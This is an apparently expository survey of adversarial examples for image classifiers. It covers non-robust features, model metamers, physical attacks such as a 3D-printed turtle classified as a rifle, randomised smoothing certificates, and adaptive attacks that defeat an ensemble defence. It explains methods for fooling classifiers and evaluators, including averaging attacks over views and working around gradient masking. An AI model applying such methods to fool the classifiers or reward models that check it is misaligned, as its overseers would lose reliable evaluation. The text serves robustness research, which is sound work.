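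Noise reveals nearby errors only if it is strong enough. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish between pairs of classes of small CIFAR-10 photographs. They tried 2,000 random changes to each image on which an attack could fool the network. Changes up to five times as long as the smallest successful attack caused an error on only about 2.6% of these images, while changes up to ten times as long caused an error on 41%. These results are compatible with the half-space formula, which for images of this size gives a 1% error rate only when the noise is about 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error.

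### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

The distance calculation doesn't explain why a classifier's answer depends on such faint changes at all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the faint patterns predict the label in test photographs as well as in training ones, although people can't see them. This is an alternative to the obvious explanation, that the dependence is a mistake in the network which more data or better training would remove.

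They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$$

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb E\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

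A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. For example, a cat's ears may be robust, while a faint texture slightly more common in photographs of cats may be non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn both kinds of feature.

To test the account, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from which a network could learn the right classes only through non-robust features. For each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set, they chose another class as a target and altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it the target label. They then replaced the true label with the target. To a person, the photographs looked normal but had the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "frog". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

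With random targets, the new network was right 63.3% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target. For example, all the dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs "frogs" and do worse than guessing. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it had evidently learned something about real frogs from invisible changes to pictures of dogs. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

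*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, suggested that the tiny changes might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the set with random targets, so visible features explain part of the original result for that set. When trained on the set with fixed targets, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so visible features do not explain the original 43.7%.

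Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the experiment works without any adversarial changes. He briefly trained a network to about 63% accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, along with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. He argued that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the first. Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the new network must be copying useful features, since copying useless ones would not help with real photographs.

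Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. The changes fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes from the standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when he used the standard attack in the same set-up. Some adversarial changes therefore contain nothing useful and exploit a quirk of one network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

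In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind is by comparing an attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If a change barely affects the other four, it has probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. Quirks accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was very small, but non-robust features accounted for most of them once it was larger. The two kinds also responded differently to mild random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, after which 95% of the images from a standard attack kept the wrong label, while 86% of those designed to fool only one network went back to the right one.

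Researchers still disagree about how real the useful patterns are. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They used ordinary training and three methods that learn from images without labels, and compared each result with the same method's accuracy on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust images kept at least 79% of normal accuracy under every method, but those trained on the non-robust images kept as little as 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit a particular way of training.

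*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a different mechanism. A network may represent more features than it has units by letting features share units, which is called superposition. The features then interfere slightly with one another. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together so that the interference adds up. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition went with greater vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so whether it causes the vulnerability there is unknown. They also say researchers still don't agree on an explanation for adversarial examples.

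The kind of flaw a search has found matters to anyone who relies on a learned score. An exploit based on a quirk of one network usually fails against a second network trained on the same data, but one based on a useful pattern often works against both, because both have learned the pattern.

### Cases that test the definition

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, asks whether networks that seem to be wrong have correctly discovered predictive features that people fail to see. The answer depends partly on what the network is predicting. People decide whether a photograph shows a cat, but whether a patient has a tumour does not depend on what a radiologist sees. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical images, and a network that uses them might sometimes be right where a doctor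 is wrong. But adding one of these patterns to a scan does not give the patient a tumour. A pattern that is good evidence in ordinary scans can therefore be worthless in a scan that a search has altered, and the altered scan is an exploit even if the pattern was a real discovery.

Other hard cases involve images of nothing in particular, such as the evolved patterns of orange and blue that a network confidently labelled "starfish". Tramèr and colleagues put inputs that people can't label in a separate "garbage class". Most classifiers have no such class, so any label they choose for pure noise will be wrong. The definition of an exploit therefore requires a high score as well as a wrong label. A network that gives noise a 10% probability for each of ten classes has not been fooled. A convincing computer-generated picture of a cat is an exploit if the target is a photograph of an actual cat,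 but not if the target is a picture in which people see a cat.

People sometimes disagree about an image's class. In the study of handwritten digits, everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified images, but people disagreed about some of the altered ones. For these, $T(x)$ has no settled value, and the number of exploits depends on how much agreement we require. The study required 70%, and a stricter threshold would have reduced the number of successful alterations. An image may also belong to two classes. Tramèr and colleagues mention a small change that makes a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and ImageNet has a class for each.

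An apparent exploit may be a correct answer marked against a wrong label in the dataset. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* found enough mistakes in standard test collections to affect which network looks best. After correcting the labels in ImageNet, the researchers calculated that a small network would beat a larger one if originally mislabelled images became just 6% more common.

According to *Deeper Riddle*, people in experiments who were asked which label a computer would give to an adversarial image chose correctly more often than chance for most of the images. This shows that people can see some of what the network responds to, but someone can guess that a computer will label an image "starfish" without seeing a starfish in it.

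Model metamers are a harder test. They are named after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different lights that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for images and sounds that are different to people but the same to a network. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise by gradient steps until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage receives its input from the matched one, so the later stages also responded in almost the same way and the network gave the same label.

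Feather and colleagues generated metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. Metamers matched to a photograph at an early stage looked like the photograph, but many matched at a late stage looked like noise. People asked to sort late-stage metamers into 16 categories did little better than chance for all ten standard vision networks in the study. Those from two speech networks sounded like noise, and people could rarely identify the word.

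A late-stage metamer of a cat photograph is an exploit by the definition above. It scores about as high for "cat" as the photograph, people see no cat in it, and a search that used the network found it. The search tried to match the photograph's activity at a late stage of the network, whereas a search for a fooling image with an extreme score tries to maximise the score. Checking for unusually high scores would not catch the metamer, nor would checking for unusual activity at the matched stage or any later one.

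Metamers show excessive invariance on a much larger scale than the altered digits, since the network responds in the same way to a photograph and to something like noise. Adversarial training made networks worse at detecting when a digit had changed class, but it made metamers easier for people to recognise, although those from late stages of the network were still harder to recognise than real photographs. These results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Training against small changes makes a network give the same answer for all inputs close to a real image, including those that really belong to a different class. It also makes the network less responsive to the noise-like patterns that otherwise make up metamers.

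Being harder to fool does not by itself make a network's metamers more recognisable. Across 26 vision networks, robustness to attack and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. In one comparison, two networks resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised one network's metamers far more often.

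Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary network. Most of the invariance is therefore specific to the individual network rather than required by the task. People might also have individual metamers that would look like noise to everyone else, but nobody can run the same search on a human brain. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap between people and networks, because changes to the networks' training and design narrowed it considerably.

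## Looking at the same input many times

Repeated observation means showing a classifier the same candidate in several views, which may differ in camera angle, distance or random noise. An input that fools the classifier in one view may not fool it in another, so comparing views can expose an exploit. This is less likely to work if the views share the same faults or if the searcher allowed for the different views.

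### Fooling every view at once

Let $E_i$ be the exploitable region in view $i$. An input that fools all of $k$ views must lie in the intersection

$$E_1\cap E_2\cap\dots\cap E_k$$

Adding a view can make this set smaller but never larger.

Suppose a search returns a candidate that fools each view with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It fools all of twenty views with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and all of forty with probability of about 0.015. So even an attack that usually works in a single view will rarely work in every one of many independent views.

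Views of the same object are seldom independent, because the same network judges them all. For example, a network that has learned to recognise a baseball by its red stitching may respond to a sheet of red stitching from any angle. Suppose 30% of candidates exploit a fault like this, which all the views share, and the rest behave as before. The chance of fooling twenty views is then

$$0.30 + 0.70\times 0.12 \approx 0.39$$

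With forty views it is 0.31, and it never falls below 0.30, however many views are used. About 78% of the candidates that still fool the observer after twenty views exploit the shared fault, as do about 97% of those that do so after forty. Beyond that, the observer learns almost nothing from more views of the same kind, though a different kind of test might still help. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of reward models scoring one answer.

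The shared part can be large. Mild random changes of view undid only 5% of the standard attacks that Crawford and colleagues tested.

The observer also has to decide how to combine the views. Requiring them all to agree rejects many real members of the class. If the classifier recognises a real cat in 98% of views, independently, it recognises the cat in all of twenty views only 67% of the time. A majority vote rejects fewer real cats, but it helps only against attacks that fool the classifier on fewer than half of the views. An attack that succeeds on each view with probability 0.4 fools the classifier on a majority of 21 independent views 17% of the time, and on a majority of 101 views about 2% of the time. An attack that succeeds on each view with probability 0.9 is almost certain to succeed on a majority, so voting makes it more effective.

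These calculations assume the candidate is fixed before any views are taken. A searcher who can query the combined result can try another candidate. If each new candidate fools all twenty views with probability about 0.12, ten candidates give a 73% chance that at least one of them does. A searcher who knows what kinds of view to expect can do better by searching directly for a candidate that fools all of them.

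### Stop signs and a turtle

Kurakin and colleagues had shown that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier when photographed, but they took the photographs from roughly one position. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) asked in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* what happens when the camera moves, as it does on a car.

They took 180 photographs of stop signs and cropped 100 of them to the edges of the sign. They then altered each one with three gradient attacks on YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects. The attacks were deliberately strong. The two with a fixed limit could change pixel values by up to 51 on a scale of 255. They printed the altered and unaltered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

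The iterative attack, which takes many small gradient steps, was the most effective at close range. YOLO detected none of the signs altered this way in the digital files. From half a metre, it detected 29% of the printed versions, compared with 65% of the unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, the fine patterns that fooled the detector up close had blurred away. It detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the iterative attack had almost no effect, and the other two attacks had no visible effect at that distance.

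This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so few signs could be compared at that distance. Second, distance does not always weaken the attack. The team also altered 30 signs by attacking a separate traffic-sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns. With one of these attacks, YOLO found 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones from half a metre, but only 7% and 30% from 1.5 metres.

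In a road test, Lu and colleagues fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It mistook one for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. The team concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would be enough to protect a car from such attacks, but left open whether someone could construct patterns that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions".

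Each of their attacks had searched for an input that fools the network in a single view. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the views into the search. Their method, called expectation over transformation, maximises an average:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(c\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x'$ is the altered version and $c$ is the label the attacker wants. $T$ is a distribution of views, and $t$ is one view drawn from it, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness. The function $d$ measures the visible difference in colour, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. At every step, the program draws a new batch of random views, calculates the gradient for each and moves along the average gradient.

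For flat images, the views combined rotations of up to 22.5 degrees with shifts, noise, and changes in size and brightness. The team altered 1,000 photographs to make the classifier give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested each altered photograph in 1,000 new views. The classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4% of views and the correct one in 0.9%. It labelled the unaltered photographs correctly in only 70.0% of views, partly because it misclassified some of them from any angle. The altered photographs therefore got more consistent labels than the real ones, so an observer who treated consistency as a sign of authenticity would have judged them more authentic.

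For solid objects, a view is a computer rendering of the object from a random angle. Each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, so the program can carry the gradient back to the pattern. Athalye and colleagues altered the surface patterns of ten virtual objects, aiming for 20 different labels per object. With the objects rotated in any direction, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4% of views on average.

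They then 3D-printed two of their designs, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. For these, the search also allowed for lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it.

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
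| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of the same objects every time. A majority vote over the photographs would give the turtle the label "rifle". Requiring every photograph to get the same label would probably expose the turtle as adversarial, since the chance that twenty independent photographs all get the label "rifle" is about 2%. But the other wrong labels were often close to the intended one, such as "revolver" and "holster", so the disagreement would be less informative to an observer who only wanted to know whether the object was a weapon.

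Multiple views still force the attacker to make larger changes. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the virtual objects than for the flat images. The attack is also not guaranteed to work for views outside the distribution the attacker chose, which matters if the observer can move freely. Some views defeat any attack but are also useless to the observer, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value.

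Three of the researchers who had raised the question soon answered yes themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), they constructed patterns that fooled YOLO and a second detector across whole video sequences, and some that worked as physical objects, although the changes had to be large.

### A vote over noisy copies

When the views are copies of an image with random noise added, one can prove how much an attacker must change the image to alter the majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible result of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Randomised smoothing uses any classifier to label many copies of the image, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common label.

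Suppose the classifier gives label A to a noisy copy of $x$ with probability $p > 1/2$. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, all the noisy copies shift by $\delta$. The vote stays the same as long as the classifier gives label A to more than half of the shifted copies.

We know only that the region labelled A contains a share $p$ of the original cloud, so we look for the shape that would lose the most from the shift. This shape consists of the points that are most common in the original cloud relative to the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the original density to the shifted density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it is highest on the side that the cloud has moved away from. In the worst case, then, label A fills everything on that side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

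To contain a share $p$ of the original cloud, the region must have its boundary at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, the length of the change. The share with label A is now

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

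This is more than a half exactly when

$$\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Every other shape loses less probability, so the bound holds for any classifier. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

Ford and colleagues used this formula for the distance to the nearest error, but applying it to a vote does not require their assumption that the boundary is flat. A small pocket of errors close to the image can fool the original classifier, but it contains too few of the noisy copies to change the majority.

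A radius of 1.16 is fairly small. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers an attacker who turns one black value white, or who changes a hundred values by just over a tenth of the scale each. But changing every value in an image of 224 by 224 pixels by the smallest 8-bit step has a length of 1.52, so the change that turned the panda into a "gibbon" would be outside the guarantee.

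The method also needs many noisy copies of the input, because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network and the program has to estimate it by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to find a value that $p$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, a finite sample cannot show that $p$ is 1. At that level of confidence, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of 1.5$\sigma$, 1,000 certify 2.5$\sigma$, 10,000 certify 3.2$\sigma$ and 100,000 certify 3.8$\sigma$, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

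Certifying one large photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Returning a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but for 12% of photographs the vote was too close for the program to give an answer. An attacker can make the vote close to prevent the program from answering.

### What a certificate leaves out

The guarantee concerns small changes to the pixel values of a single image. Rotating a photograph or moving it sideways by a few pixels can change those values by far more than the radius, although the content stays the same. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the guarantee as invariance under additive perturbations.

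As in the tests on handwritten digits, a certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. If the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a fox image "cat", the procedure certifies the wrong label with the same radius of 1.16.

This matters most for an unlimited search, which does not start from a real image. In the example of two Gaussian classes, the classifier's boundary is flat. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged and that the certified radius is then the true distance to the boundary. This distance is 3, give or take 1, for a typical member of class A, and 30 for the exploit $10m$, which lies far outside the class. An observer who took a large certified radius as evidence of class membership would therefore be more confident in the exploit than in a typical member.

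### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. When no certificate was required, the classifier used for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of images correctly, while the one used for a radius of 3 labelled 44% correctly.

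Later systems clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, work with a version in which a diffusion model removes the noise in one step and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The proof still holds because it allows any classifier, including the two models combined. But the diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise wrongly, and the cleaned image then differs from the images the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that caused the most damaging errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report the highest certified accuracy to date for changes of limited Euclidean length on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

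*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that taking five votes on each noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered ordinary accuracy. The system can take several votes on the same copy because its denoising is itself partly random. Taking more votes favours whichever label is already ahead. With two possible labels, a label that wins 60% of single votes wins 68% of five-vote majorities, while one that wins 40% of single votes wins only 32%. This helps on easy images but can hurt on hard ones, where the correct label may be behind.

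Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the need for repeated views by building networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. If the network's top class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn the lead. This certificate always holds, whereas smoothing's has a small chance of being wrong. A network with two billion parameters reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of the same type. At a radius of about 0.14 it reached 41.2%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where the researchers also trained on artificially generated images, their best network reached 81.7% at 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing had already achieved 37% on ImageNet at a radius of 1 in 2019, on a sample of 500 images, so a certain guarantee still comes with lower certified accuracy.

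*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) keeps the noise but replaces most of the counting with a calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It also reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images against changes whose absolute values add up to 3, while the best earlier method in its comparison certifies 29.2%. However, the calculation treats the network as linear close to the image. Cohen and colleagues' proof does not assume this, so the two kinds of certificate do not offer the same protection.

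### A defence built from several resolutions

Smoothing needs thousands of passes through a network for each image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to get much of the benefit in a single pass. Partly inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye, they gave a network four copies of each image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy also had random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour.

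Fort and Lakshminarayanan also added a second set of observers inside the network by training a simple classifier to read the label from each intermediate layer. When they attacked the final output of an ordinary network, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted the correct label. An attack on an early, middle or late layer mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. In terms of the intersection argument, the layers seemed to share only some of their faults.

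The defence combines the layers' scores using a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer can dominate with unusually large numbers. Then, for each class, it finds the highest remaining score from any layer and subtracts it from every layer's score for that class. Finally, it uses the third-highest layer score for each class. With these steps, an attacker gains very little by completely fooling one layer.

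Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the scale. Their best version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Under attack, it still correctly classified about 72% of images on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result was about five percentage points above the best published one.

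These numbers fell sharply when other researchers designed attacks specifically for this defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the publicly released version and strengthened their attack one step at a time. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
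|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same search against a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over random views | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more views and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The standard attack had missed many errors because it followed unreliable gradients. The random noise and shifts change the score at every query, so the gradient from any one query is a poor guide to the nearest error, and CrossMax made this worse. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues confirmed it by retraining the final layer so that every image was certain to have an error within the attack's reach. The original attack found the error only 60% of the time.

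The attackers got around the masking by attacking a simpler copy and by averaging over many random views, the method that produced the turtle. The low overlap between layers had misled the defenders for a similar reason. They had measured it with attacks aimed at one layer, which need not fool the others. An attack aimed at all the layers together found inputs that fooled them all.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported that almost no accuracy remained, but Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its own limit on how much an image could change. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the permitted change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error,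 and the table gives their corrected results.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which combined all 54 layers of the network. In this preliminary test, the defended network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it. The defence still makes the network harder to fool, though by much less than it first appeared.

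Some successful attacks may make an image really look like something else, in which case the network has made no mistake and the attack is not an exploit. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Most people saw the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain, as the network did. But these were two selected images of very low resolution, and a short list of labels makes agreement more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their alterations made visual sense and others did not.

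### Separating the views from the search

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also searched without a limit on the size of the change. They started with a plain grey square and followed the defended network's gradient towards a chosen CIFAR-100 class for 400 steps, which produced recognisable pictures of apples, people and other subjects. The same procedure gave noise with an ordinary network, and suggestive patterns but not real pictures with the best adversarially trained network. All three networks classified the defended network's apple as an apple, but each of the other two apples was classified as one only by the network used to make it.

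Small changes easily fool this network, yet a search using it led to a recognisable apple. This counts against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's proposal that networks whose attacks look meaningful to people will also be robust. The two experiments used different searches. Zhang and colleagues used every method they knew to find the worst image within a small distance of a photograph, while the search from the grey square followed the gradient wherever it led. The recognisable result shows where that path leads, but it does not rule out unrecognisable images with equally high scores that a more thorough search could find.

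Experiments with the image-and-caption model CLIP can separate the effect of the views from that of the search. Fort and Lakshminarayanan searched for an image to match a caption about the University of Cambridge, adding one part of the method at a time.

| Views used in the score | How the search builds the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed view | One full-resolution grid of pixels | Noise |
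| Random noise | One full-resolution grid of pixels | Mostly noise, with a hint of structure |
| Random noise and shifts | One full-resolution grid of pixels | The shapes of buildings |
| Random noise and shifts | A sum of images at many resolutions | A fully recognisable picture |

Fort and Whitaker developed the last of these into a method called Direct Ascent Synthesis. They write the image $I$ as

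$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}(P_r)\Big)$$

where $P_r$ is an image $r$ pixels across, $r$ runs from 1 to 224, and "resize" enlarges each image to the full 224 pixels. The tanh function keeps the pixel values within the permitted range. The search adjusts all of these images together for 100 steps. At each step, it averages the gradient over 32 randomly shifted and noisy views and over three versions of CLIP.

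In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, searching over ordinary pixels produced the usual meaningless patterns. Using many views and several models together gave the image some structure, but it became coherent only when the search also built it from several resolutions. Using several resolutions without the shifts and noise was not enough either. The number of models mattered much less, since one was sufficient and three were slightly better, although a few versions of CLIP gave poor pictures for no obvious reason.

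The resolutions may help because they make the search take larger steps towards broad shapes than towards noise. Each value in a coarse image affects a whole block of pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of theirs. For the image 8 pixels across, each block contains 784 pixels. The sum grows in proportion to the number of pixels if their gradients have the same sign, but only with the square root of that number if the signs are random, because the gradients then mostly cancel. This is probably only part of the explanation, and Fort and Whitaker say that a complete theory is still missing.

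The views and the resolutions have different effects. Averaging over views changes the score, so a pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place scores badly, however it was found. This shrinks the exploitable region for everyone searching it, including attackers.

Building the image from several resolutions changes which high-scoring images the search is likely to reach, but not the score of any image. The sum still includes the full-resolution grid, which can produce any picture by itself, so every exploit remains available. The method therefore helps someone who controls the search and wants good pictures from it, but it does not protect against an attacker, who can optimise ordinary pixels instead.

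The search from the grey square is harder to classify. It used ordinary pixels and still produced recognisable images, so that result is due to the defended network, which had learned from noisy, shifted copies at four resolutions. Training a network on many views may therefore achieve more than averaging an existing network's scores over them. But the images were only 32 pixels across, and the comparison with CLIP was not controlled. The search also took simple gradient steps, and gradient masking had already made such steps unreliable on this network, so a search designed for the defence might still find unrecognisable images that score highly.

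## Observers who choose where to look

An observer that can move can look at an object once, work out what is still uncertain, and choose the next view to settle it, rather than taking views at random. This makes the attacker's search harder. The search that produced the turtle averaged over a distribution of views that the attacker had fixed in advance. When the observer chooses, the views depend on the candidate object, because changing its surface changes what the observer sees and therefore where it looks next.

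Suppose a pattern fools a classifier from nine tenths of the positions that a camera can reach. If four positions are picked at random, the pattern will work from all four 66% of the time. A camera that can locate the other tenth needs only one move to reach a position where the pattern fails. But if the pattern works from every reachable position, choosing where to look is no better than moving at random. A searcher can therefore try to find a pattern that works from all of them. With a copy of the observer, a searcher can also calculate the path the observer will take, or look for a pattern that makes the observer stay where it is.

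### Information gain

To choose a view, the observer needs some measure of how much the view is likely to tell it. The usual one is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the label. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for labels with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, measured in bits. If $b$ is what the observer has retained from earlier views, $y$ is the label and $o$ is the next observation, the gain is

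$$I(o;y\mid b)=H(y\mid b)-\mathbb E_o\big[H(y\mid b,o)\big]$$

For example, suppose an observer sees either a cat or a life-size photograph of a cat, and thinks the two equally likely. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. Another view from the front would look the same in both cases, so the observer would gain no information. Suppose a view from the side gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever object is there. The observer would then assign a probability of 0.9 to one object and 0.1 to the other, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The side view gains 0.53 bits, so the observer should choose it.

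A greedy policy always takes the best next view, which can be short-sighted. Suppose the view from behind would settle the question, but the camera can get there only through a position that gives no useful information. With two moves left, a greedy camera goes to the side and gains 0.53 bits, then gains nothing more if its second move can only take it back to the front. A camera that plans both moves gains nothing from the first and 1 bit from the second.

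The observer calculates all this from its own probabilities, so a pattern that misleads it about the label may also mislead it about which view to take next. Its uncertainty can also fall without its accuracy improving, since it can become certain of the wrong answer.

### A camera that learns to move

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, built a system of this kind for recognising faces. At each step, a standard face-recognition network turns the current view into a list of 512 numbers. A perception model combines this list with those from earlier views to form the system's belief about the face. A policy model uses this belief to set the camera's rotation, which can be about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. The system stops after four steps and decides whether the face belongs to the person in another picture.

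Wu and colleagues trained the system to reduce its errors, and it never calculates information gain. They used computer-generated faces whose appearance changes smoothly with the camera angle, so they could use calculus to find how a slightly different move would have changed the error and adjust the policy accordingly. They proved that, with one common training objective, unlimited data and an unlimited model, the best policy is the greedy one. A real network does not meet those conditions, so training aims for the greedy policy but is not guaranteed to reach it.

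In the tests, an attacker added patterned glasses covering 8% of the image to a face, to make the system either mistake the wearer for a particular other person (impersonation) or fail to recognise the wearer (dodging). The only patches used in training were random noise. Wu and colleagues ran four standard attacks on 100 pairs of faces for each goal. The strongest, Face3DAdv, averages over camera angles of up to 15 degrees, much as the turtle search did.

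Averaged over the four attacks and both goals, the moving camera cut the success rate from 98% without a defence to 4.4%, which is the fall of about 95% that the paper reports. Accuracy on unaltered faces rose from 88.9% to 90.5%. The alternatives that Wu and colleagues tested all worked from a single view. They included compressing the image, smoothing it, finding the patch and blanking it out, and training on adversarial patches. Against Face3DAdv, the best of them let through 22% of impersonation attempts and 20% of dodging attempts, compared with 7% and 14% for the moving camera.

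Not all of this improvement came from choosing the views. The table shows Face3DAdv's impersonation success rate as Wu and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time.

| System | Successful impersonations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network combining random views | 77% |
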